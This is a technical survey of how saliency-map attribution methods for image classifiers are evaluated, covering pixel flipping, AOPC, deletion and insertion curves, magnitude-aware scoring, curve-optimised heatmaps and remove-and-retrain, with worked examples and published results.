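# Pixel flipping and deletion/insertion curves for evaluating attribution methods

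## Pixel flipping and region perturbation, 2015 to 2017

Pixel flipping tests attribution methods, which explain an output of a trained image classifier by scoring each pixel of the input image for its importance to that output. An experimenter alters the pixels one after another, highest score first, and reruns the classifier after each change. If the scores are right, the output should fall fast. The experimenter plots the output against the share of pixels altered and grades the method by the area above or below this perturbation curve. A mostly Berlin-based group of researchers introduced the test on handwritten digits in July 2015 and extended it to photographs two months later. The deletion and insertion scores of 2018 work on the same principle.

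### Attribution and faithfulness

A classifier is a function f that maps an image x to a number, such as its score for the class "boat". An attribution method returns one number for each pixel. These numbers form a heatmap, or saliency map, when laid out on the image grid and coloured. Some methods produce only positive numbers, while others also produce negative ones, with positive scores marking evidence for the class and negative scores evidence against it.

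A heatmap is faithful to the degree that its scores reflect what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and called it dangerous to conflate the two. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, and it then misleads people because it looks right.

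Faithfulness is hard to measure because, unlike the images used to test a classifier, attributions have no correct labels to compare with. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that an expert could write down the true explanation only by already understanding how the network decides, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as pixel flipping, and these do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with pairs of explanations that two accepted measures rank in opposite order.

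Two easier tests are to ask people whether a heatmap looks sensible and to check whether the high scores fall inside the outline of the object. Both compare the heatmap with what a person would look at, but a classifier may depend on something else. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics from small patches of the image. The two performed almost equally well on the class "horse", with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vectors. But the Fisher vector heatmap for one horse photograph put nearly all its weight on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner, and it changed completely once the researchers removed the tag. For "boat", the weight lay on the water below the hull. A test that rewarded heatmaps for covering the horse would have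 given the copyright-tag heatmap a low score, even though it showed a flaw in the classifier. This evidence is itself a heatmap, made with the researchers' own attribution method, so it illustrates the problem better than it proves what the classifier used.

Object outlines fail even for a classifier without such flaws. The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, so the blank pixels there matter to the answer even though they lie outside the object.

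### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The first method tested was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The classifier first runs forwards and produces its output f(x). LRP then passes that number back through the layers to the pixels. Each neuron divides its share, called its "relevance", among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i sent the weighted signal z(i,j) to neuron j, it receives the fraction z(i,j) / Σ z(·,j) of neuron j's relevance, where the sum runs over everything that fed j. Neuron i's own relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it fed. Since each layer passes on exactly what it received, the pixel scores sum to the output. The denominator can come close to zero,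 so a variant called ε-LRP adds a small constant ε to keep the division stable, which makes the sum slightly inexact. Another variant, αβ-LRP, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

Attribution scores can sum to a classifier's output and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a linear classifier's output is divided among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. These scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign, so they cannot distinguish inputs that support the class from inputs that count against it. Infinitely many other divisions also satisfy the sum rule. The scores therefore had to be checked in some other way, and pixel flipping was used to do this.

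### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixels to run from −1 (white) to 1 (black) and trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 units each, which reached 99.2% accuracy. They flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1, swapping white and black. MNIST suits this operation because nearly all its pixels are close to white or black.

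They computed LRP scores for the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set, flipped pixels in several different orders, and tracked the average prediction. When they started with the highest-scored pixels, the prediction for the true digit dropped sharply. When they started with the pixels scored closest to zero, it declined very slowly. They then repeated both runs over all ten digits, comparing the true class with the strongest wrong class. The two orders again gave different results, and flipping the highest-scored pixels first soon led the network to predict another digit. For the ten-digit average, they also plotted a run that flipped pixels in random order, which was the first use of random ordering as a control in this line of work.

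A further run flipped only blank pixels with high positive scores. The prediction again fell fast, and threes turned into eights. An 8 differs from a 3 by the strokes on the left that close its two loops. Blank pixels at those places are evidence for a 3, so LRP gives them high scores. Flipping multiplies a pixel's value by −1, which turns white to black, so flipping the highest-scored blank pixels draws in the missing strokes. This result supports the outline argument, because a mask of the digit's ink would have counted all of those pixels as irrelevant.

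The researchers used a different procedure for negative scores. They computed the heatmap of a 3 for the wrong class, 8, and flipped the pixels that LRP had marked as evidence against an 8. The prediction for 3 fell steeply, and after an intermediate number of flips the network classified the image as an 8. The procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for 9 rose only moderately.

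So LRP's ranking separated the pixels that changed the output from those that hardly affected it. But the experiment tested no other method, and its authors conceded that digits gave LRP a mild advantage, because a network learns them well and what it learns probably resembles what people look for. They called the procedure a starting point and noted that flipping would not carry over to photographs, because a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

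### From single pixels to regions

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned pixel flipping into a general procedure for colour images. The journal version (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2016) has the same title and uses the same formula. It appeared online that year and in print in November 2017.

The procedure begins by cutting the image into regions and sorting them by heatmap score. This gives an ordered list r₁, r₂, …, r_L, with the most relevant region at the front. Next comes a function g that destroys the information in one region, for instance by filling it with noise. Applying g down the list produces a series of ever more damaged images:

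x₀ = x, and xₖ = g(xₖ₋₁, rₖ) for k = 1, 2, …, L

Damage accumulates, since each step starts from the image that the previous step left behind. Samek and colleagues called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The last step is to measure how far the output has dropped at each stage and take the average. The result is the area over the MoRF perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L and averaged over all images

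A steep early fall makes the later terms large as well, so a higher AOPC is better. The formula uses only the heatmap's ordering of the regions, so two heatmaps that rank the regions the same way get the same AOPC, even if their values differ.

Let a three-feature classifier be f = 3a + 2b + c, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5, so that f = 12. Removing a feature, which here means setting it to zero, lowers the output by 3 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c. LRP applied to this one-layer function returns the same scores, so it ranks c first, then b, then a. A sensitivity map scores each feature by the size of its partial derivative, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. The derivatives are 3, 2 and 1, so the sensitivity map ranks the features in the reverse order.

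| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| c, b, a (by contribution) | 12, 7, 3, 0 | 6.5 |
| a, b, c (by derivative) | 12, 9, 5, 0 | 5.5 |
| Average of all six possible orders | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 6.0 |

The drops in the first row are 0, 5, 9 and 12, which average 6.5. The derivative order scores below the average of all orders, which is the expected score of random removal. The derivatives are still correct, since a unit change in a does move the output more than a unit change in c. But they measure the effect of small changes, while the test measures the effect of setting a feature to zero.

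### LRP, deconvolution and sensitivity maps compared

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with random ordering and two older methods, sensitivity maps and deconvolution. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards from the output through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. They tested on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, SUN397, MIT Places and ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet challenge set). They used two classifiers from other researchers without changing them. One was trained on MIT Places and used for both Places and SUN397, and the other was trained on ImageNet. They computed every heatmap for the class the network had predicted, so the test needed no true labels.

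The regions were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. Samek and colleagues filled them with random colours from a uniform distribution, stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out random variation. They used random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. The region size roughly matched the network's convolution filters and let 100 steps cover a fair part of the image. They limited the test to 100 steps because of computing time, since two configurations already took about 36 hours on a workstation. The test therefore evaluates only the top of each ranking, not the order of regions in the other 84% of the image.

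LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with ε-LRP slightly ahead of αβ-LRP. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random ordering. Sensitivity maps did worst. On MIT Places they started out better than random ordering, but on SUN397 their curve ran below it, meaning that perturbing regions at random damaged the prediction more than following the map. The classifier was the same in both cases, and Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to SUN397 images lying outside the network's training data, where the derivatives describe a function that training did not properly constrain. Critics later raised a similar concern about images in which many squares had been replaced with noise.

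This failure would have gone unnoticed without the random control. Noise lowers the output wherever it is added, so even a worthless heatmap gets a positive AOPC, and the score means little without a chance score for comparison. The margin above chance also depends on the images. It was much larger on ILSVRC2012, where images often show a single object against an unimportant background, than on the other two datasets, whose cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. The control is still used. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of models that read brain recordings, shuffled the recording channels at random for each sample and got an AOPC of 0.052. One of its candidate heatmaps, gradient times input averaged over many samples, scored only marginally higher.

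Second place in the ranking depended on the size of the region perturbed. In the journal version, Samek and colleagues repeated the comparison with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. LRP led at every size, but deconvolution beat the sensitivity maps only at 9 and 19 pixels and lost to them at the smaller sizes. Their explanation is that deconvolution highlights patterns as large as the network's 11-pixel-wide filters, and destroying a single pixel barely disturbs such patterns.

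AOPC also depends on the classifier. Samek and colleagues found that it rose with accuracy as they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They took this as a hint that heatmaps could help judge networks. Because AOPC varies with the network, comparing values from different networks does not show which attribution method is better.

### The authors' stake in the result

The five researchers who proposed the region test had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, and LRP performed best in the test. They wrote that LRP "does not artificially benefit" from the evaluation, because the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance and does not use the rule that scores must sum to the output. If anything, they argued, the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because they had designed it for classifiers where an output of zero means complete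 uncertainty, which was not true of the networks in the experiment. They had also kept LRP's earlier settings without tuning them.

The evidence supports the claim about the sum rule. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues used the same test to choose between versions of LRP for Fisher vectors, and the version that scored best breaks the sum rule. But they also write in the appendix that grading a heatmap by damaging the image ["follows the semantic behind LRP"]. Positive relevance is supposed to mark whatever supports the prediction, and removing support should lower the output. LRP and the test therefore use the same notion of importance, while sensitivity maps use a different one. Samek and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that sensitivity analysis targets a slightly different problem. In the worked example, the derivative order likewise scores worse even though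 it contains no error.

A 2020 experiment by some of the same researchers is better evidence that the test can produce results unfavorable to LRP. Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on two ImageNet networks and filled the removed pixels by inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from a reference image to the real one, produced by far the steepest initial fall in the score, but the fall later levelled off. After 10% of the flips, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues concluded that Integrated Gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, an image whose small changes alter the network's output without altering what a person sees. That reading is reasonable, but it implies that a fast drop need not mean the heatmap has found the whole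 pattern behind a prediction.

### Removing the least relevant regions first

The opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), reads the list of regions from the end, so that step k damages region number L + 1 − k. A good heatmap should now keep the output high for as long as possible. The main text of the 2015 preprint defines only MoRF. The first statement of LeRF is in the preprint's appendix, together with a score for the gap between the two curves, the area between perturbation curves (ABPC):

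ABPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(xₖ under LeRF) − f(xₖ under MoRF)], summed and averaged as before

In the three-feature example, ranking by contribution gives outputs of 12, 7, 3 and 0 under MoRF and 12, 9, 5 and 0 under LeRF. The differences are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so ABPC, their mean, is 1.0. Samek and colleagues introduced ABPC mainly to compare ways of perturbing a region. A suitable method should remove information about the class when applied to relevant regions and preserve it when applied to the others. In the journal version, they replaced the whole passage with the experiments on region size.

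*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) plotted three curves for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first (MoRF), pixels in random order, and the lowest-scoring pixels first (LeRF). As expected, the MoRF curve fell fastest. *MambaLIFT* (2026) still grades heatmaps by the difference between the areas under the LeRF and MoRF curves.

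"Least relevant" is ambiguous, though, when scores can be positive or negative. The lowest scores in an LRP heatmap are negative and mark evidence against the class, so removing those pixels first can raise the output. The near-zero pixels of the digit experiment, which are closer to the ordinary meaning of irrelevant, fall in the middle of such a ranking. *MambaLIFT* avoids this problem by ranking pixels by absolute score, but this puts strong evidence both for and against the class at the top, and removing the two kinds under MoRF changes the output in opposite directions.

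In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2019) computed AOPC for several attribution methods, removing either the most relevant regions first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF), with 100 random orderings of each image as the control. They concluded that the two versions measure different things. A method may identify the few regions that most affect a prediction but rank the rest badly, and running MoRF on only the first sixth of an image would not reveal the bad ranking.

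## Deletion and insertion curves, from 2018

Samek and colleagues had stopped removing regions after about a sixth of the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, continued until the whole image was black. They added a second test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in order of their scores. The two tests, deletion and insertion, became common measures of faithfulness for image classifiers. Deletion is the same procedure as MoRF removal, although Petsiuk and colleagues did not cite the earlier work.

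### The two algorithms

Both algorithms take a classifier f, an image, a heatmap and the number N of pixels to change at each step. They track the probability that f assigns to the class it predicts for the intact image.

Deletion works as follows:

1. Record the probability for the intact image.
2. Set the N highest-scored remaining pixels to zero and record the new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is zero.
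4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion runs the other way:

1. Blur the whole image strongly and record the probability.
2. Restore the N highest-scored pixels that are still blurred and record the new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until the original image is back.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels restored and compute the area under the curve.

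Both areas lie between 0 and 1. With a good heatmap, the probability should fall early under deletion, giving a small area, and rise early under insertion, giving a large one. Over a full run, AOPC is roughly the starting output minus the average height of the deletion curve, so for the same image and replacement value, a low deletion score corresponds to a high AOPC.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for the two tests because restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. If the restored region is oval, for example, the classifier may report a balloon. This problem is less severe with a blurred canvas, which lacks fine detail but leaves no sharp border around the restored region. The blurred canvas also gave higher insertion scores for every method they tried.

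For deletion, they set pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because they wanted the prediction to fail as quickly as possible. Blurring a small region hardly affects the prediction, since a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse information that survives the blur. But a black patch also has a sharp outline, so the balloon problem applies to deletion too. The curve may fall because the patch removes what was under it or because the patch itself changes the prediction.

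### RISE and the claim to measure causes

RISE, the attribution method in the same paper, applies thousands of random soft-edged masks to copies of the image and records the class probability for each masked copy. It then averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities, so a pixel scores high if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding-window method on the ImageNet validation set, using two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, as classifiers. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, using gradients as weights. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time.

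| Attribution method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but its lead over LIME in VGG16 deletion was only 0.0034, and its scores there had a standard deviation of 0.0025 between runs. The comparison did not include a random ordering as a baseline, so it does not show how much better than chance any of the four methods was.

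The scores are also weak evidence of which classifier has better explanations. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet50, the more accurate network, but this is true only for insertion. All four methods had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. A likely reason is that a less confident classifier starts from a lower probability, which reduces the area under both curves regardless of the heatmap.

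They called deletion and insertion "causal metrics", in contrast to tests that compare a heatmap with a box drawn by a person. The name is partly justified, because the experimenter changes only the pixels, so any change in output is caused by them. But the effect is specific to one sequence of altered images. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog whenever at least one ear is visible. Blackening the first ear changes nothing and blackening the second removes the prediction, so the curve falls only at the second ear, although both ears matter equally in the original photograph.

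RISE darkens pixels towards zero and measures the probability, which is nearly the same procedure as the deletion test used to evaluate it. LRP was similarly close to pixel flipping. This similarity does not guarantee a good score, however, since the sliding-window method also covers parts of the image and scored worse than Grad-CAM on both networks.

### Insertion as removal in reverse

If both tests use the same replacement value, insertion is LeRF removal run backwards. After k insertions in a d-pixel image, the k highest-scored pixels show their original values and the rest show the replacement. LeRF removal reaches the same image after replacing the d − k lowest-scored pixels. The two curves are therefore mirror images, and the areas under them are equal.

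The three-feature classifier from the previous section shows this, with c ranked first, then b, then a, and zero as the replacement value.

| Procedure | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, or MoRF removal | 12, 7, 3, 0 | 5.33 |
| Insertion | 0, 5, 9, 12 | 6.67 |
| LeRF removal | 12, 9, 5, 0 | 6.67 |

The deletion and insertion areas add up to 12, the output for the full input. If a classifier only adds up its features, the amount deletion has removed at each step equals the amount insertion has added, so the two scores always rank heatmaps the same way.

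Deletion and insertion scores can differ when features interact, which is a reason to report both. Suppose the output is 1 if either a or b is present, and c is irrelevant. The orders a, b, c and a, c, b both give the insertion curve 0, 1, 1, 1, because a alone is enough. Deletion gives 1, 1, 0, 0 for the first order and 1, 1, 1, 0 for the second, so it penalizes the second heatmap for ranking b below c. If the classifier instead needs both a and b, insertion distinguishes the two orders and deletion does not.

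Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state the mirror relation as an equation in which the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area. But their "deletion" removes the least relevant pixels first and plots the loss of output. Petsiuk and colleagues defined deletion as removing the most relevant pixels first, so the equation does not make their deletion test redundant. Their insertion test uses blur, so it mirrors LeRF removal into blur, which can give a different area from LeRF removal into black.

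### Consistency across images and between tests

Because of the mirror relation, earlier evidence about MoRF and LeRF also applies to deletion and insertion. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and explained its output on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours, and computed AOPC for both orders. They also computed a faithfulness correlation, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates its score with the change in output.

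To find out whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low under MoRF, and to 0.13 with random colours.

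The averages over all 10,000 images were nonetheless very precise. A test can therefore show which method does better on average without reliably showing which heatmap is best for a single image. The low α may be partly because the best method really does vary from image to image. The experiment cannot separate this from noise in the test because the correct heatmaps are unknown.

The tests also ranked the methods differently. With the mean colour, gradient times input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues gave two reasons. The first is that edge-like heatmaps rank flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing them with the mean colour destroys little information. The second is that gradient times input gives some pixels negative scores, and LeRF removes those pixels first.

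They then correlated the scores image by image. The correlation between the MoRF and LeRF scores ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for a version of SHAP, a method based on game theory. High values are good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so a positive correlation means an image with a good score on one test tends to have a bad score on the other. Both scores probably depend on how fragile the prediction is, because a fragile prediction collapses quickly whichever pixels are removed first. The faithfulness correlation was almost unrelated to MoRF, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.34.

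These results come from one small network and from the first tenth of each ranking. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found a similar result in a broader comparison, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy heatmaps, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three combinations of network and dataset.

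With ResNet-50, pixel flipping ranked even a heatmap of random numbers highly, which Stassin and colleagues took as a sign that the metric is unreliable. The spatial pattern of the damage may explain this result. A random heatmap scatters black pixels over the whole image and disturbs every local texture, while a smooth heatmap blackens one compact area. Stassin and colleagues noticed a related effect in gradient-based heatmaps, which have scattered high scores and usually beat other methods on these metrics. So part of a deletion score can come from how the removed pixels are arranged, regardless of how much each one matters.

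### Scoring magnitudes as well as order

Like AOPC, the deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, illustrated this with a heatmap for a bird photograph. They multiplied its values by increasing coefficients and applied a softmax, which preserves their order. The four resulting heatmaps ranged from a broad region to a narrow spot, yet all had the same deletion and insertion scores. A viewer would conclude from the broadest heatmap that the network used much of the picture, but from the narrowest that it used one small part.

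They proposed three further metrics:

- **Sparsity** is the highest score divided by the mean score, after rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1. A narrow heatmap has a high value.
- **Deletion correlation** is the linear correlation between each region's score and the drop in output when deletion reaches that region.
- **Insertion correlation** does the same for the rises in output during insertion.

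Unlike the correlations, sparsity does not involve the classifier's output, so it describes a heatmap's appearance and cannot measure faithfulness. On a ResNet50 that classified bird species, five attribution methods had deletion correlations between 0.32 and 0.57, with RISE highest, but insertion correlations between −0.12 and −0.04. Gomez and colleagues concluded that these methods were not designed to give proportionate scores. The shape of the insertion curve may also lower the insertion correlations. If the probability stays near zero until enough of the bird is visible, the first regions restored have the highest scores but barely raise it.

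In the same experiment, RISE came fourth of five on both deletion and insertion. It beat Grad-CAM, as it had in 2018, but lost to three methods that Petsiuk and colleagues had not tested.

In 2024 Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, combined order and magnitude in one score, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). It compares two curves during insertion. One is the class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the share of the heatmap's total magnitude that belongs to the pixels inserted so far. The gap between them at each step is a penalty:

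MAS insertion = area under the probability curve − area under the penalty curve

For deletion, where lower is better, MAS adds the penalty, and the second curve tracks the share of magnitude that remains.

In the three-feature example, the scores 5, 4 and 3 match the contributions of c, b and a, so the penalty is zero throughout. The scores 100, 2 and 1 give the same order and the same insertion curve, but the first feature now has 97% of the magnitude and contributes only 42% of the output, so the penalty is 0.55 after one step. Walker and colleagues showed the effect on a photograph of a warplane, where a noisy heatmap had a slightly larger insertion area than a clean one, 0.992 against 0.975. After the penalty, the noisy heatmap scored 0.809 and the clean one 0.908.

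MAS also ranked methods more consistently across images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, Krippendorff's α rose from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. However, Walker and colleagues had chosen three attribution methods whose heatmaps look very different, partly because some are noisier than others. A score that only ranked heatmaps by noise would also be highly consistent on these methods, so consistency is weak evidence that MAS measures faithfulness.

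The penalty also assumes that output should grow in proportion to attribution. If either of two features is enough to produce the full output, equal scores seem fair. But inserting the first feature then produces the full output with only half the total attribution magnitude, which incurs a penalty of 0.5.

### Training heatmaps on the curves

If the areas measure faithfulness, a method could search for the heatmap with the best areas. Gradient-based training cannot do this directly because the pixels are sorted by score. A tiny change to one pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the area stays the same and the gradient is zero. Two methods published in 2026 replace the sort with a smooth approximation.

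In *Learn to Rank*, released in April 2026, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues trained a separate network, AHA, to produce heatmaps for a fixed classifier. Their approximate ranking assigns each image region partly to several neighbouring ranks. Adding up the first k ranks gives a soft mask over the top k regions. They used these masks to blend the image with a replacement, ran the classifier on the result, and adjusted AHA to lower the area under the deletion curve and raise the area under the insertion curve. AHA can optionally train for a few more steps on the image it is explaining.

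They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The scores below are averages over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. TIS measures the effect of leaving out sets of patches. MDA, from 2025, already optimised the two curves, but it ran a separate search for each image.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
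|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 0.4556 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |

Without the extra steps, AHA had a lower combined score than TIS, which does not train on the curves. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA with the extra steps did much better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.1576 against 0.2748) but worse on insertion (0.6079 against 0.6267).

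In October 2026 Møller and colleagues presented Ra-NEM, which also trains a network to produce heatmaps. The insertion area is the average output over every possible number k of visible pixels, so they drew k at random, kept the top k pixels, and trained the heatmap network to keep the predicted class probable. MDA and AHA had already optimised the curves directly, although Møller and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier method that did.

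On 1,000 ImageNet images, Ra-NEM had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score for three of four classifiers. It scored 0.607 on ResNet50, 0.468 on ConvNeXt and 0.506 on a vision transformer. RISE came second on ResNet50 with 0.568. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395, far behind RISE at 0.532. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM did worse on VGG16 because it predicts a heatmap in one pass, without checking it against the classifier's output for that image.

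Their case for this approach is conditional, as their title suggests. If one accepts that the curves define faithfulness, then optimising them is the principled way to get a faithful heatmap, and other methods reach that goal only indirectly. They add that one ranking can be optimal for every number of pixels k only if the best set of k pixels always lies inside the best set of k + 1. They concede that this is arguably unrealistic for many models, but point out that any method that returns a single heatmap assumes it too.

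The objection to such training is that a high score then partly reflects fit to the test. The network producing the heatmap could learn which pixels to blacken to disrupt the classifier, whether or not they mattered in the intact image. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call the two scores proxies for explanation quality. To reduce it, they trained on grid regions of varying size instead of single pixels and penalised isolated peaks. Møller and colleagues used black, blur and noise during training so that the network would not adapt to one replacement value, but their main evaluation also uses black and blur.

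Schinagl and colleagues also tested AHA on other metrics. It came first on ROAD, a removal test that replaces pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours, and second to MDA on MAS. These results are evidence that AHA is not narrowly fitted to one replacement value. However, both metrics also remove pixels and measure the same output, and MAS includes the deletion and insertion curves in its formula.

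A small experiment with a planted shortcut provides more independent evidence. It used a ViT-B/16 classifier retrained with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier correctly classified all sunglasses pictures with the circle. An AHA network trained on the original classifier at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but its heatmap moved towards the circle over five extra steps with the retrained classifier. This illustrates that the extra steps can shift the heatmap towards evidence known to matter, but does not measure how often they do so.

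Another of their experiments suggests that a heatmap can score well without being based on much information about the particular classifier. They trained AHA for ViT-B/32, a related network with larger patches, and used its heatmaps unchanged to explain ViT-B/16. The insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.650, higher than the 0.624 of MDA heatmaps optimised for ViT-B/16. When they transferred heatmaps from ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32, the score was slightly lower than MDA's, at 0.683 against 0.708. The two networks probably rely on much the same parts of an object, so a heatmap that locates those parts can score well on either.

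## Retraining the model on altered images, from 2018

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is an off-distribution input for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, meaning that it is unlike the training data. Nothing in training makes the model's output on such an image reliable. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of the information under the grey pixels, or it may be the image's difference from the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) built a new test around this objection to AOPC and similar measures in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

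They showed how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, little better than guessing among 1,000 classes. But a network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

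### Remove and retrain

Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new classifier on the altered images before measuring anything:

1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
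3. For each copy, train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest should take away what any classifier would need, so lower accuracy after retraining is better. The result applies to a method's heatmaps over a whole dataset and cannot be used to grade a single heatmap. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, made from ImageNet, the bird collection Birdsnap and the food collection Food-101.

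The table gives the accuracy after replacing 90% of the pixels. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared computes gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, squares them and averages the results, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Random ordering and the edge detector are controls.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
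|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random ordering | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The three basic methods did worse than random ordering on every dataset, although they had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random ordering, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients without squaring them, did not. Squaring a single heatmap made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so squaring alone does not explain the gain. Hooker and colleagues noticed, but did not explain, that the two successful methods tended to remove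 whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Information in the data and information used by the model

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, but the heatmaps explain the original one. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and the original classifier uses only the first. A faithful heatmap ranks the first pixel highest and the second lowest. After ROAR removes the first pixel, the retrained classifier learns to use the second and accuracy stays the same, so the heatmap gets no credit for its top-ranked pixel.

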